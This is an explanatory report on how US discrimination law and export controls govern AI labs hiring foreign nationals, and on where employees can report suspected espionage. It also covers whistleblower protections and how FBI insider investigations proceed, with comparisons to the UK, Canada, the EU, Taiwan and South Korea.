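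Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, the country a person or their ancestors came from. It covers hiring, pay, promotion and assignments, including who may join a project. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, explained in an informal staff letter (2004) that Title VII allows a citizenship requirement unless its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025) restates the principle. A firm that rejected Chinese citizens and hired French and Indian ones would invite a claim of national-origin discrimination, because nearly everyone it excluded would share one national origin.

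Title VII's national security exception applies only when a federal statute or executive order imposes the security requirement. Visa-holders may also be able to bring a claim under 42 U.S.C. 1981, which several federal appeals courts have read to forbid discrimination against people for being non-citizens.

The Justice Department's guidance describes how to check export status without breaking these rules:

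- ask about it only for jobs that involve controlled items, and tell the person why;
- keep the check apart from the Form I-9, which employers use to confirm permission to work;
- never state in an advert that export law requires a particular citizenship.

The penalties, however, give a cautious legal department a financial reason to reject an applicant it is unsure about. A wilful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Section 1324b set the fine for a first finding of citizenship discrimination at $250 to $2,000 per person, before adjustment for inflation.

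### The SpaceX suit and the General Motors settlement

In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them because of their citizenship status. According to the complaint, SpaceX wrongly told applicants that export law let it hire only citizens and green-card holders. The vacancies included jobs for cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

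SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said in a court filing that export law imposes "strict limitations on whom it can employ", according to General Counsel News' *US Department of Justice Drops Immigration Case Against SpaceX*. It also argued that the Justice Department's administrative judges held office unlawfully. In November 2023 a federal court in Texas halted the proceedings while it considered that argument, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) reported.

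In February 2025, a month after the change of administration, the Justice Department moved to dismiss its case against SpaceX with prejudice, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025). Dismissal with prejudice meant that the department could not bring the same claims again. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reported on 3 March that the dispute was over. No judge ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated or whether it had read export law correctly.

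General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a related case. The Justice Department had found that the carmaker required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport during its export checks. The passport was unnecessary because a green card is enough to show that its holder is a US person. General Motors had also combined the export check with the work-permission check, and so asked new employees for documents they did not have to provide.

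Federal enforcement now gives more attention to employers who prefer foreign workers. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with Company that Discouraged U.S. Workers*, from 2026, announced that Compunnel Software Group would pay $313,420 over adverts that, among other things, excluded citizens and permanent residents. The department still pursues the older kind of complaint, and its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* reports that in March 2026 a manufacturing and distribution company agreed to correct its incomplete description of who counts as a US person.

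### "SpaceX cannot hire Chinese nationals, but AI labs can"

This common claim is partly right about practice but wrong about the law. Rocket technology falls largely under the ITAR, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. SpaceX therefore has almost no way to show its rocket designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa.

Neither set of export rules stops SpaceX from hiring that person for a job with no access to controlled data. A Chinese citizen who has a green card or asylum can work on the rockets themselves. Even by the government's account, SpaceX hired permanent residents throughout the period.

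AI laboratories can hire Chinese visa-holders for most research jobs because most of their staff never need controlled information. A laboratory would need a licence, however, before such an employee joined a chip-design team that uses controlled technology. The restriction depends on the technology involved, and rocket companies have much more controlled technology than AI laboratories do.

### Three applicants for one job

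Suppose an AI laboratory advertises for an engineer to work on its own chips, using technology that the EAR controls for export to China. Three people who grew up in China apply. One is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, one is a Chinese citizen who got a green card two years ago, and one is a naturalised US citizen.

The firm may ask all three whether they have permission to work in the United States, whether they need visa sponsorship and, because of this job's duties, whether they are US persons. It should ask every other applicant for the job the same questions.

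| Applicant | Licence for the chip technology? | Further questions the firm may ask | What the firm may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes, before seeing any of it | Citizenship and permanent residency, to work out which licence applies | Reject the person for being of Chinese origin |
| Chinese citizen with a recent green card | No | Proof of US-person status, in a document the applicant chooses | Demand a Chinese passport or announce that only citizens may apply |
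| Naturalised citizen | No | Proof of US-person status, if it asks everyone in the role | Treat the person differently from someone with a US birth certificate |

The firm can hire the visa-holder and assign other work until the licence arrives. Section 1324b also lets it decide that a licence is too much trouble to obtain. But if it regularly obtained licences for Indian engineers and never sought them for Chinese engineers, it would need to show that the reason was the licensing policy, not the applicants' origin.

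A firm may prefer a naturalised citizen to an equally qualified green-card holder, but it may not rank a naturalised citizen below a native-born one. In a case the Justice Department closed in December 2025, a naturalised citizen alleged that a staffing company withdrew a job offer after she showed it her naturalisation certificate. The company agreed to $5,600 in back pay.

If the job involved only the laboratory's training code, and that code contained no controlled technology, the firm would need no export licence for any of the three and would have no export-control reason to ask about citizenship.

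No federal law flatly bans questions about relatives abroad, foreign income or links to a talent programme, and a firm that asks them of everyone in a sensitive role can defend them as security questions. A recruiter who asked them only of applicants with Chinese names would create evidence for a Title VII claim.

### Should frontier labs limit foreign staff?

Some politicians want restrictions to go further. In January 2026 eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, as The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026) reported. They argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people overseas, and that the Energy Department could not properly vet the roughly 3,200 Chinese nationals it cleared in a year. Their reasoning would apply equally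 to a company.

Officials have considered something similar for companies. Just Security, citing The Information, says that administration officials suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at US laboratories, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order.

The senators' point about pressure is serious, but a foreign government can still reach an employee's relatives whatever passport the employee holds. A ban on "foreign persons" would miss green-card holders. Even a ban on Chinese citizens would miss naturalised Americans with parents in Shanghai, and it would exclude people who left China because they opposed its government.

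A broad ban would also deprive AI firms of skilled researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so the figure overstates how many people a ban would affect, but some of the rest could take their skills to a competitor abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop advanced AI from spreading in any case.

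The Just Security article proposes matching vetting to access instead. Most staff would get only a check of their status and of government watch lists. People who test dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties, and those able to move raw weights would face scrutiny modelled on government clearances. This would focus vetting where an insider could do the most harm. However, someone who emigrated at 25 will nearly always have more foreign contacts than someone who did not, so the burden would still fall mainly on immigrants. The article gives no evidence of how often such questions identify agents. Past enforcement against researchers with ties to China has harmed innocent people.

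California law requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on an applicant from an outside company to tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop firms from checking for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. The same rule lets an innocent applicant correct a mistake, such as a match with somebody else's name. A June 2026 presidential memorandum offers AI companies government help with vetting. Agencies could then keep the sensitive material and send the firm only a recommendation, but a wrongly flagged applicant would find it much harder to learn why.

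Others argue for giving foreign researchers a secure status sooner. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, recommended green cards for everyone who earns a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited US university. The case for faster citizenship rests on security as well as economics. Citizens can sponsor their parents to move to the United States, which would remove a foreign government's easiest means of pressure. They can also hold security clearances, so investigators with access to intelligence files could vet them. Chinese applicants often wait many years for a green card because the law caps each country's share, and citizenship normally takes another five.

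A faster route to a green card would also benefit a foreign agent. Export licensing stops applying once the employee has a green card, so the immigration check would have to catch whatever the licence review might have found. The White House has shown little interest in the idea. According to Lawfare, its science adviser Michael Kratsios said at a July 2025 event that attracting top scientists was valuable, but he proposed no change to visas or immigration.

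### The UK and Canada

Britain has no general deemed-export rule. Its controls apply mainly when technology leaves the country, with narrow exceptions for weapons of mass destruction, so a London laboratory would not normally need an export licence to show a Chinese employee its chip designs. British discrimination law is stricter than Title VII, because the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race. A "no Chinese citizens" rule would be direct discrimination unless an exception applied. One exception allows proportionate measures to safeguard national security and, unlike the American one, does not depend on a specific statute or order.

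In Canada, companies that handle listed defence goods must register with the government and assess the security risk of each employee with access. Provincial law governs most other employers. Ontario, home to much of the country's AI industry, bars employers from discriminating on the basis of citizenship, except where the law requires or authorises a distinction.

The American arms rules also apply to foreign companies that receive US military data, and can conflict with discrimination laws in those companies' own countries. A Canadian firm, for example, might have to keep an employee with a second passport off a project. Section 126.18 of ITAR lets such a firm rely on a clearance from its own government, or screen the employee for substantive contacts such as regular travel and business ties, instead of excluding them for nationality alone.

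## Where can a complaint about state-directed conduct go?

No single US office handles complaints that an employee of an AI firm is working for a foreign government. The FBI deals with crimes, the Commerce Department with exports, the Treasury with sanctions and foreign investment, and a unit of the Justice Department with undeclared political work for foreign interests. An employee who suspects a colleague has to work out which office fits the facts, usually without knowing whether a government is involved.

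Suppose two engineers, Maria and Tom, work at a Californian AI laboratory. Maria has twice seen a colleague photograph a screen showing a training recipe, and has heard him talk about starting a company abroad. She has evidence of a possible theft, but none that a state is involved. Tom has sold three bland reports to an overseas consultancy, which now wants an internal document. His chat history might contain evidence of state direction, but he may have broken his contract by accepting the work.

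### The firm's own channels

Any employee, and usually any contractor, can report a concern to a manager, the security team, the legal department or an anonymous hotline. The firm can act on conduct that is not a crime, such as Tom's undeclared side job, and can cut off someone's access the same afternoon. Without Maria's report, the firm would probably never learn of the photographs.

The legal department will normally take over a serious report, partly to keep the inquiry confidential. The lawyers act for the company, so Tom can't assume that what he tells them will stay private. Maria will probably hear that someone is looking into it and little else, because the firm has to preserve evidence and avoid spreading an accusation that may be false.

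*FinCEN Launches New Whistleblower Webpage* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises companies to test that anonymous reporting pages deliver messages to the right people, and to catch reports that never go through the hotline. A worried employee may well tell a team leader first. Mondaq's *Iran-Related Whistleblower Tips* (2026) advises banks to route reports around anyone they implicate, and to have investigators look at behaviour, business partners and documented risk instead of nationality or language. This advice would suit an AI laboratory equally well.

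Internal channels often fail because the firm has reasons to keep quiet. US law imposes no general duty on a company to tell the police that an employee stole its secrets, and publicity can alarm investors and customers. If the firm quietly dismisses an employee who stole secrets, he may do it again at his next employer, and nobody is likely to investigate who wanted them. Even an anonymous complaint can expose the person who made it, since an accused employee with only two people near his desk can guess who reported him.

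### The FBI

The FBI takes tips online, by phone and at its field offices. Anyone may submit one, whatever their citizenship, without giving their name. The FBI investigates theft of trade secrets, economic espionage and recruitment by foreign intelligence services, so it is the only office on this list that could pursue every version of Maria's suspicion. It can't open a case merely because her colleague comes from a particular country.

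Staff compare tips with existing files and pass promising ones to a field office, where an agent may call the tipster for details. After that the tipster usually hears nothing, and can't tell whether agents are running a secret inquiry or nobody thought the tip worth pursuing. A company tends to learn more because prosecutors need its help to show that the stolen information was secret and that the company took care to protect it.

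Tips also get lost. The FBI admitted that in January 2018 staff on its telephone tip line failed to send the Miami office a warning about a man who killed 17 people at a Florida school the following month. A company with a contact at the local field office is more likely to reach a specialist than an employee who fills in the public form.

Tom should talk to his own lawyer before he calls. Reporting the consultancy does not give him immunity for anything he has already handed over, and lying to a federal agent is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A lawyer can approach the bureau first and try to agree terms. Tom should also keep the messages, payment records and account names, since the consultancy can delete its profile in minutes.

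### Export enforcement at the Commerce Department

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of violations*, anyone who learns that an export violation has occurred or may occur can notify the Office of Export Enforcement at BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Tipsters can use BIS's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* to name the companies and people involved and attach supporting documents. A special agent may contact them. They can stay anonymous, but BIS warns that it may be unable to investigate an anonymous tip that lacks detail. If they give their names, BIS keeps them from the public, and tipsters can ask it to limit who sees them inside the bureau.

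A report can end in no action, a warning letter, formal charges or a referral to the Justice Department, according to PRIA's *Report Export Rule Breakers* (2026), a summary of a Commerce notice. The form includes no promise to tell the tipster the outcome.

Much of what an AI laboratory would hate to lose is not under export control, which limits what an employee can report as an export violation. BIS has withdrawn its rule on model weights, so Maria's account of a photographed training recipe might not describe a violation. That changes if the material concerned advanced chips, or if it went to a company on the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive even ordinary US technology. Maria probably doesn't know where the photographs went. A tip can also implicate the employer if the employer showed controlled chip designs to a foreign colleague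 without a licence.

BIS also has limited resources. In its *Issue Brief*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls the bureau's ability to enforce its controls "seriously lacking". Companies with good lawyers can also complicate an inquiry. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a Singapore-based data-centre company, a big Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A transfer to prosecutors does not in itself show that anyone buried the matter.

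Congress may start paying people who report export violations. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would fund these rewards from the resulting penalties. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. IAPS says the bill is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. The proposal suits chip smuggling, where companies earn large sums that the government can seize, better than cases where an engineer copied a document.

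### The Treasury's reward programme

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs a reward programme for whistleblowers. FinCEN's *Submitting a Tip* lists the Bank Secrecy Act, which deals with money laundering, and three laws behind US sanctions. The list does not include the main export-control statute, although people often describe the programme as covering both sanctions and export violations.

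The programme matters to an AI employee if the buyer or paymaster is under sanctions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that tips could also concern newer rules, based on the same sanctions law, that limit American investment in foreign technology companies and transfers of sensitive data. A founder who took stolen code abroad and raised money from US investors might fall under these rules even if nobody could prove the theft.

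People in the United States or abroad may qualify for an award, according to FinCEN's *OWB Whistleblower Bulletin* (2026). FinCEN accepts anonymous tips, including through a lawyer. It confirms receipt and issues a reference number, which is more than most tipsters get elsewhere. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program* explains that the agency shares information with the offices that enforce these laws, including the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section. Under a rule proposed in April 2026, FinCEN could also pass tips to BIS and foreign police.

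Awards can be 10% to 30% of the money the government collects, but The Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that payments will not begin until the rule is final. The government may have little to collect from a salaried engineer, and the programme does not cover a theft that involves neither sanctions nor money laundering.

### The foreign-agent unit and the investment committee

Anyone can write to the Justice Department unit that enforces the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The act requires people who do political work, public relations, fundraising or lobbying in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign interest to register publicly. The unit can write to a suspected agent and demand an explanation or a registration. The complainant normally gets no report back, but can check the public register for a filing.

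Photographing a training recipe is not political work, so the unit could do nothing with Maria's tip. Tom's tip would fall within its remit only if the consultancy had asked him for something like an article attacking chip controls. In February 2025 the attorney general also limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign government actors. Acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general is a separate crime. It is closer to what people mean by spying, and suspicions about it belong with the FBI.

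The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, can review foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology. It accepts public tips about deals that the parties did not report. Maria could contact it if she suspected an investor, for instance a foreign fund whose board observer kept asking for technical documents. The committee could limit the fund's access to information, or recommend that the president block or unwind the deal. The law makes its proceedings confidential, so Maria might learn the outcome only if the company announced it. The committee has no power over an employee as such, and if a foreign company merely hired her colleague, it would have no investment to review.

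### Congress and the press

Anyone can contact a member of Congress. A member's staff can pass a complaint to an agency and ask for a reply. A committee can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but it cannot prosecute. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November 2026 into the commerce secretary's handling of the Singapore case, and that a committee chairman published records of chip licences. Congress is most useful when the complaint is that an agency ignored a report. It is poorly suited to testing whether a particular engineer works for a ministry, because members have no duty to keep the engineer's name confidential and may want publicity. The Constitution also shields members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so an engineer wrongly named by a senator on the Senate floor could not sue the senator.

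A journalist can investigate a story that every official channel has declined, and can ask questions abroad that an American agent cannot. But reporters cannot compel a bank or a foreign company to produce records, and publishing a suspicion warns the suspect. A source also takes a larger legal risk by going to the press than by going to officials. No federal shield law stops a judge from ordering a journalist to identify a source, and the trade-secret immunity that protects reports to officials does not extend to the press.

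### What the firm can do in court

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over a stolen trade secret. The company must show that the theft more likely than not happened, but it doesn't have to allege that a government was involved. A court can order the defendant to return files and stop using them, and can award damages, up to triple the amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. It cannot bar an engineer from taking a new job simply because of what the engineer knows.

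In extraordinary circumstances a judge can order officers to seize a laptop or drive without warning its owner. The firm must show, among other things, that:

- an ordinary court order would fail because the person would evade it;
- the firm is likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the person took it improperly;
- the person actually has the item and would hide or destroy it if warned.

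The court keeps what the officers take and must hold a hearing within seven days. The firm has to post security, and someone who suffers a wrongful seizure can sue for damages. Judges rarely grant these orders. In her colleague's case, Maria's two sightings would probably not be enough to get one, because she doesn't know which device holds the photographs or whether he still has them.

A civil suit can cover misconduct abroad if part of that misconduct happened in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld damages against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, for worldwide sales of products built with Motorola's trade secrets, partly because Hytera had promoted them at American trade shows. Evidence and payment are harder to obtain when the defendant keeps its records and assets in China. Suing a foreign government directly is harder still because the law gives foreign governments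 broad immunity. Prosecutors may also ask a judge to pause a civil case while they investigate, and the accused can use the suit to demand the firm's documents.

The company can also complain to the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can have customs officers stop imports made with stolen secrets. It usually decides within a year and a half and awards no damages. A 2011 appeals court ruling lets it act even when the theft took place entirely abroad. In 2021 the commission banned imports of certain batteries from SK Innovation, a South Korean company, for ten years after finding that it had destroyed evidence in a dispute with LG. The two companies settled soon afterwards. The commission can block only physical goods, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that data sent over the internet are not "articles" that the commission can exclude. It could therefore stop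 imports of chips made from a stolen design, but it could not block a chatbot that runs on stolen weights in a foreign data centre.

### What protects the person who reports

The best protection for someone reporting espionage is 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). A person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a sealed court filing. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

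The immunity lets Maria describe the training recipe to an FBI agent. It doesn't let her break into her colleague's account to find the photographs, because the section doesn't protect unlawful access. It also doesn't stop the laboratory from dismissing her. For protection against dismissal, she would rely on California's Labor Code, which forbids employers from punishing staff for telling the government or a manager about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. A California appeals court held in 2013 that this includes reports about co-workers.

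The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, protect only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the threshold for a serious risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Theft of a training recipe would rarely meet that threshold. A security employee might qualify more easily by reporting that the firm had broken its published promises on protecting model weights, since the rules also cover violations of SB 53 itself. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports.

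No federal whistleblower law yet specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. He tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

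The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that most coverage presents as a safety bill, would also protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal leading AI technology. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not ruled within 180 days, go to court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them.

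| Law | Who it protects | Where the report can go | Does it cover espionage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b) | Anyone, against trade-secret claims only | Government officials, a lawyer, a sealed court filing | Yes, like any other suspected violation |
| California Labor Code | Employees, against retaliation | Government bodies, managers | Yes, if the employee reasonably suspects a crime |
| SB 53 | Certain safety staff, against retaliation | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers | Only through a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 |
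| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former staff and contractors, against retaliation | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Yes, including security lapses |

Sayidali and colleagues point out that most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, which leaves out many warnings about dangerous but lawful AI. These laws therefore give more protection to someone who reports theft committed for a foreign power than to someone who reports an unsafe model, because theft is already a crime.

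A contract may deter people from reporting even when they have a legal right to do so. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, argues that severance and confidentiality agreements deter AI staff from approaching the government. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His concern was safety, but an engineer who wanted to report a colleague's theft after leaving could face the same kind of agreement.

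### When the report is wrong

Maria's legal risk depends a good deal on how she words her report. She can support the statement "I saw him photograph the screen on Tuesday and Thursday." Calling him a Chinese spy would accuse him of a crime without evidence, and if she said it to colleagues or a reporter, he might be able to sue her for defamation. California law gives some protection to good-faith reports to an employer with a legitimate interest in the matter. It also protects reports to the police, but since 2021 it has not protected reports the person knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth.

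The colleague can bring a claim of national-origin discrimination if the firm investigates him because of his surname or ignores the same conduct by an American. Some federal courts hold an employer liable for dismissing someone based on a biased report that it didn't check properly. A firm can defend itself much better if it examines the logs before it considers the person's nationality.

The colleague can refuse to answer the FBI's questions and can ask for a lawyer. He can also refuse an interview with his employer, but in most states the firm may dismiss him for it. If the firm hired outside investigators and then dismissed him, federal credit-reporting law entitles him to a summary of what they found, but not to the names of their sources. He can file a discrimination charge with the EEOC and sue for defamation. In California, he usually has 300 days to file the charge, and he has one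 year to sue.

These remedies are slow, and a foreign employee may have to leave the country before they conclude. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A defamation suit can take years. Even if he eventually wins, he may have to pursue the case from abroad and explain a gap in his CV to prospective employers.

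### Britain, the EU, Taiwan and South Korea

Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authorisation for a foreign power or with the intention of benefiting one. A person acting for a foreign power can be guilty if they should reasonably have known they were doing so, whereas the American espionage statute requires that the person intended to benefit a foreign power or knew that the act would. British prosecutors who rely on intention to benefit a foreign power need not identify which one. If Tom had worked in London, his failure to ask who the consultancy's client was could have counted against him.

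An employee in Britain who thinks a foreign state has approached him could report it to MI5 or the police. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on insider risk and publishes guidance on fake recruiters, but it does not investigate individual suspects. Britain's register of foreign influence also has a stricter tier for Russia and Iran. Since July 2025, almost anyone carrying out activities in Britain at the direction of either state has had to register, and failing to do so can be a crime even if the person took no secrets. China was not in that tier when the register opened.

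British law protects workers who tell their employer about a suspected crime. Under strict conditions, it can also protect disclosures to the press, which American trade-secret immunity does not cover. British dismissal law also differs from American law. An employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal, and the employer must then show that it had reasonable grounds for believing the allegation and investigated it reasonably. A firm that sacked Maria's colleague on her word alone would probably lose.

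The EU leaves espionage to its member states. The Netherlands widened its law in 2025 to punish people who pass sensitive information to a foreign government even when it is not a state secret. EU whistleblowing rules require companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Few American complainants can expect the same. But the EU rules cover breaches of EU law in listed fields and do not apply to national security, so whether a report of spying qualifies depends largely on the country. The EU's trade-secret directive also exempts people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

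Taiwan and South Korea can prosecute some thefts of technology without proving who asked for them. Each government keeps a list of core technologies, emphasizing fields such as advanced chipmaking. Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, sets a prison term of five to twelve years for taking listed secrets for a foreign or Chinese body. It also makes using them abroad without permission a separate offence, which prosecutors can prove without evidence of a government's involvement. South Korea imposes at least three years in prison for sending its core technologies abroad, and since July 2025 it has been enough that the person knew they would be used there.

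An engineer who took a listed chip process to a private start-up abroad could face a severe sentence in Seoul or Taipei without proof that a foreign government knew. That makes a complaint easier to act on, but a conviction for the export offence does little to show whether a state was behind it. The lists also leave gaps, since a new method for training language models may not be on them.

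## How does an investigation proceed, and what did the OpenAI recording case show?

An inquiry into a suspected insider usually begins inside the firm, with a log entry or an object that nobody can explain, and the FBI gets involved only if someone reports it. Investigators can identify who took something within days, but learning who wanted it can take years, and they may have to make an arrest before they know. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, nine days after staff found a hidden recorder. More than six weeks after the arrest, prosecutors had still charged him only with secret recording.

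### From an anomaly to a referral

Most anomalies have ordinary explanations. A burst of downloads may come from an engineer setting up a new laptop, or from an AI coding agent running under the engineer's account. A stolen password can also make an innocent employee look dishonest, so the security team needs to check who was using the account.

The firm then has to preserve evidence. Many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks or months, so someone has to switch that off. A specialist copies the laptop's entire drive and calculates a hash, a string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. Everyone who handles the original signs for it. A manager who looks through the laptop may change the dates on its files, and a defence lawyer can then argue that the firm tampered with the evidence.

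The firm then has to choose between dismissing the employee and waiting. Dismissal ends the person's access, but it also gives them a reason to wipe a phone, warn a contact or leave the country. Waiting gives investigators a chance to see where the material goes, but more of it may leave in the meantime. A firm can reduce that risk by quietly narrowing the employee's access while it watches.

How closely the firm works with the FBI in this period can affect which evidence a court admits. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so a company can search its own offices and laptops and hand over what it finds. If agents tell the company what to search, a judge may treat the company as acting for the government and exclude evidence that agents would have needed a warrant to collect.

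### What investigators can compel

In an affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice released in an unrelated case, an FBI agent said the bureau's methods include physical surveillance, interviews, financial records, grand jury subpoenas, search warrants and court-approved interception. Agents who suspect a foreign government can also use intelligence powers, which are subject to different legal standards and much more secrecy.

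| Power | Who approves it | Main test | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation letter | Investigators | None beyond the request | An online provider keeps its records for 90 days, renewable once |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor, in the grand jury's name | Relevance to a criminal inquiry | Bank, phone and company records, or testimony |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause that the place holds evidence of a crime | Devices, homes, the contents of online accounts |
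| Criminal wiretap order | A judge | Probable cause, and a showing that ordinary methods will not do | Live calls and messages, for up to 30 days at a time |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to a national security investigation | Subscriber details, call records, financial and credit records, but not the contents of messages |
| Foreign-intelligence surveillance order | A judge of a special secret court | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Live communications and, with a further order, covert searches |

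National security letters don't require a judge's approval, and they usually come with an order barring the bank or phone company that receives them from telling the customer. They are useful early in an investigation, when agents want to know whether an engineer has been phoning a consulate or receiving money from abroad. The recipient can challenge the letter in court.

The surveillance order comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. If the target is a US person, the government must show that the person knowingly and secretly gathers intelligence for a foreign power, in a way that involves or may involve a crime. The test can be looser for a visa-holder, where working for a foreign government while in the United States may be enough. Alfozan has had a green card since 2020, so the stricter test would apply to him. Agents therefore need some evidence that a green-card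 holder works for a state before they can get a surveillance order, the tool best suited to finding more evidence.

Foreign records are harder to get. An American subpoena has little force over a foreign government, and one that did recruit the engineer is unlikely to hand over the proof. Investigators often depend on evidence from the American side of the conversation, such as messages on a phone seized under a warrant. They need the phone most when the messages were sent through an encrypted service like WhatsApp, which cannot give them the text of ordinary messages.

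### Two inquiries at once

The FBI is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service. Its criminal investigators want evidence they can present to a jury, while its counterintelligence investigators want to know who the handler is, what the foreign service already has and whether it has recruited anyone else. These aims can conflict, because an arrest ends the chance to watch the suspect, and using an intercept in court reveals the surveillance to the foreign service.

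Until 2001, Justice Department procedures kept intelligence investigators largely apart from prosecutors. After the 11 September attacks, Congress made it easier to use foreign-intelligence surveillance in cases that might end in a prosecution, and an appeals court upheld the closer cooperation in 2002. Intelligence and criminal investigations now commonly share files and staff. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that Linwei Ding's prosecutors included two lawyers from its Counterintelligence and Export Control Section.

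If prosecutors want to use evidence from a surveillance order, they must notify the defendant. The judge normally reviews the order without showing the application to the defence. To avoid exposing a source, prosecutors may leave out the charge that depends on it and bring one they can prove with evidence from a laptop and a security camera.

These investigations take specialised staff. In October 2026, news outlets reported unfilled counterintelligence posts at the FBI, which the bureau denied. Outsiders can't easily check because the FBI doesn't publish detailed staffing figures for this work. A shortage would probably do the most harm when a firm has only a suspicion, since those cases need months of surveillance. The speed of Alfozan's arrest is weak evidence of whether the FBI is short of staff, because OpenAI had found the device and traced it to an employee itself.

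### Charge, warn, watch or remove

Agents who think they have found something can ask prosecutors to bring charges, the only outcome that always gives the accused a public chance to answer. They can also give warnings, for example by telling an engineer that a friendly consultant is an intelligence officer, or by telling the employer enough to change the engineer's duties. A warning works well for someone who has been naive, but it makes someone who is already committed more careful.

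FBI agents may prefer to keep watching an engineer if they hope to identify a network or persuade the engineer to work for them against the recruiter. The firm may not know they are watching, and it continues to employ a person who may be stealing from it.

The government can also try to deport a foreign national. The State Department can revoke a visa on much weaker evidence than a criminal court would accept. Someone with a green card can contest deportation before an immigration judge, and the government can't deport a citizen. A deported engineer also takes whatever they remember to the country the government was worried about.

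### Why a lesser charge often comes first

Prosecutors can arrest someone on a complaint that shows probable cause for a single crime. If a suspect may be about to leave the country, prosecutors have good reason to charge the simplest crime they can prove and keep investigating. After an arrest they normally have 30 days to obtain an indictment, and a defendant who insists on a speedy trial can force them to be ready within about ten weeks, not counting time that the law excludes. A grand jury can add charges later.

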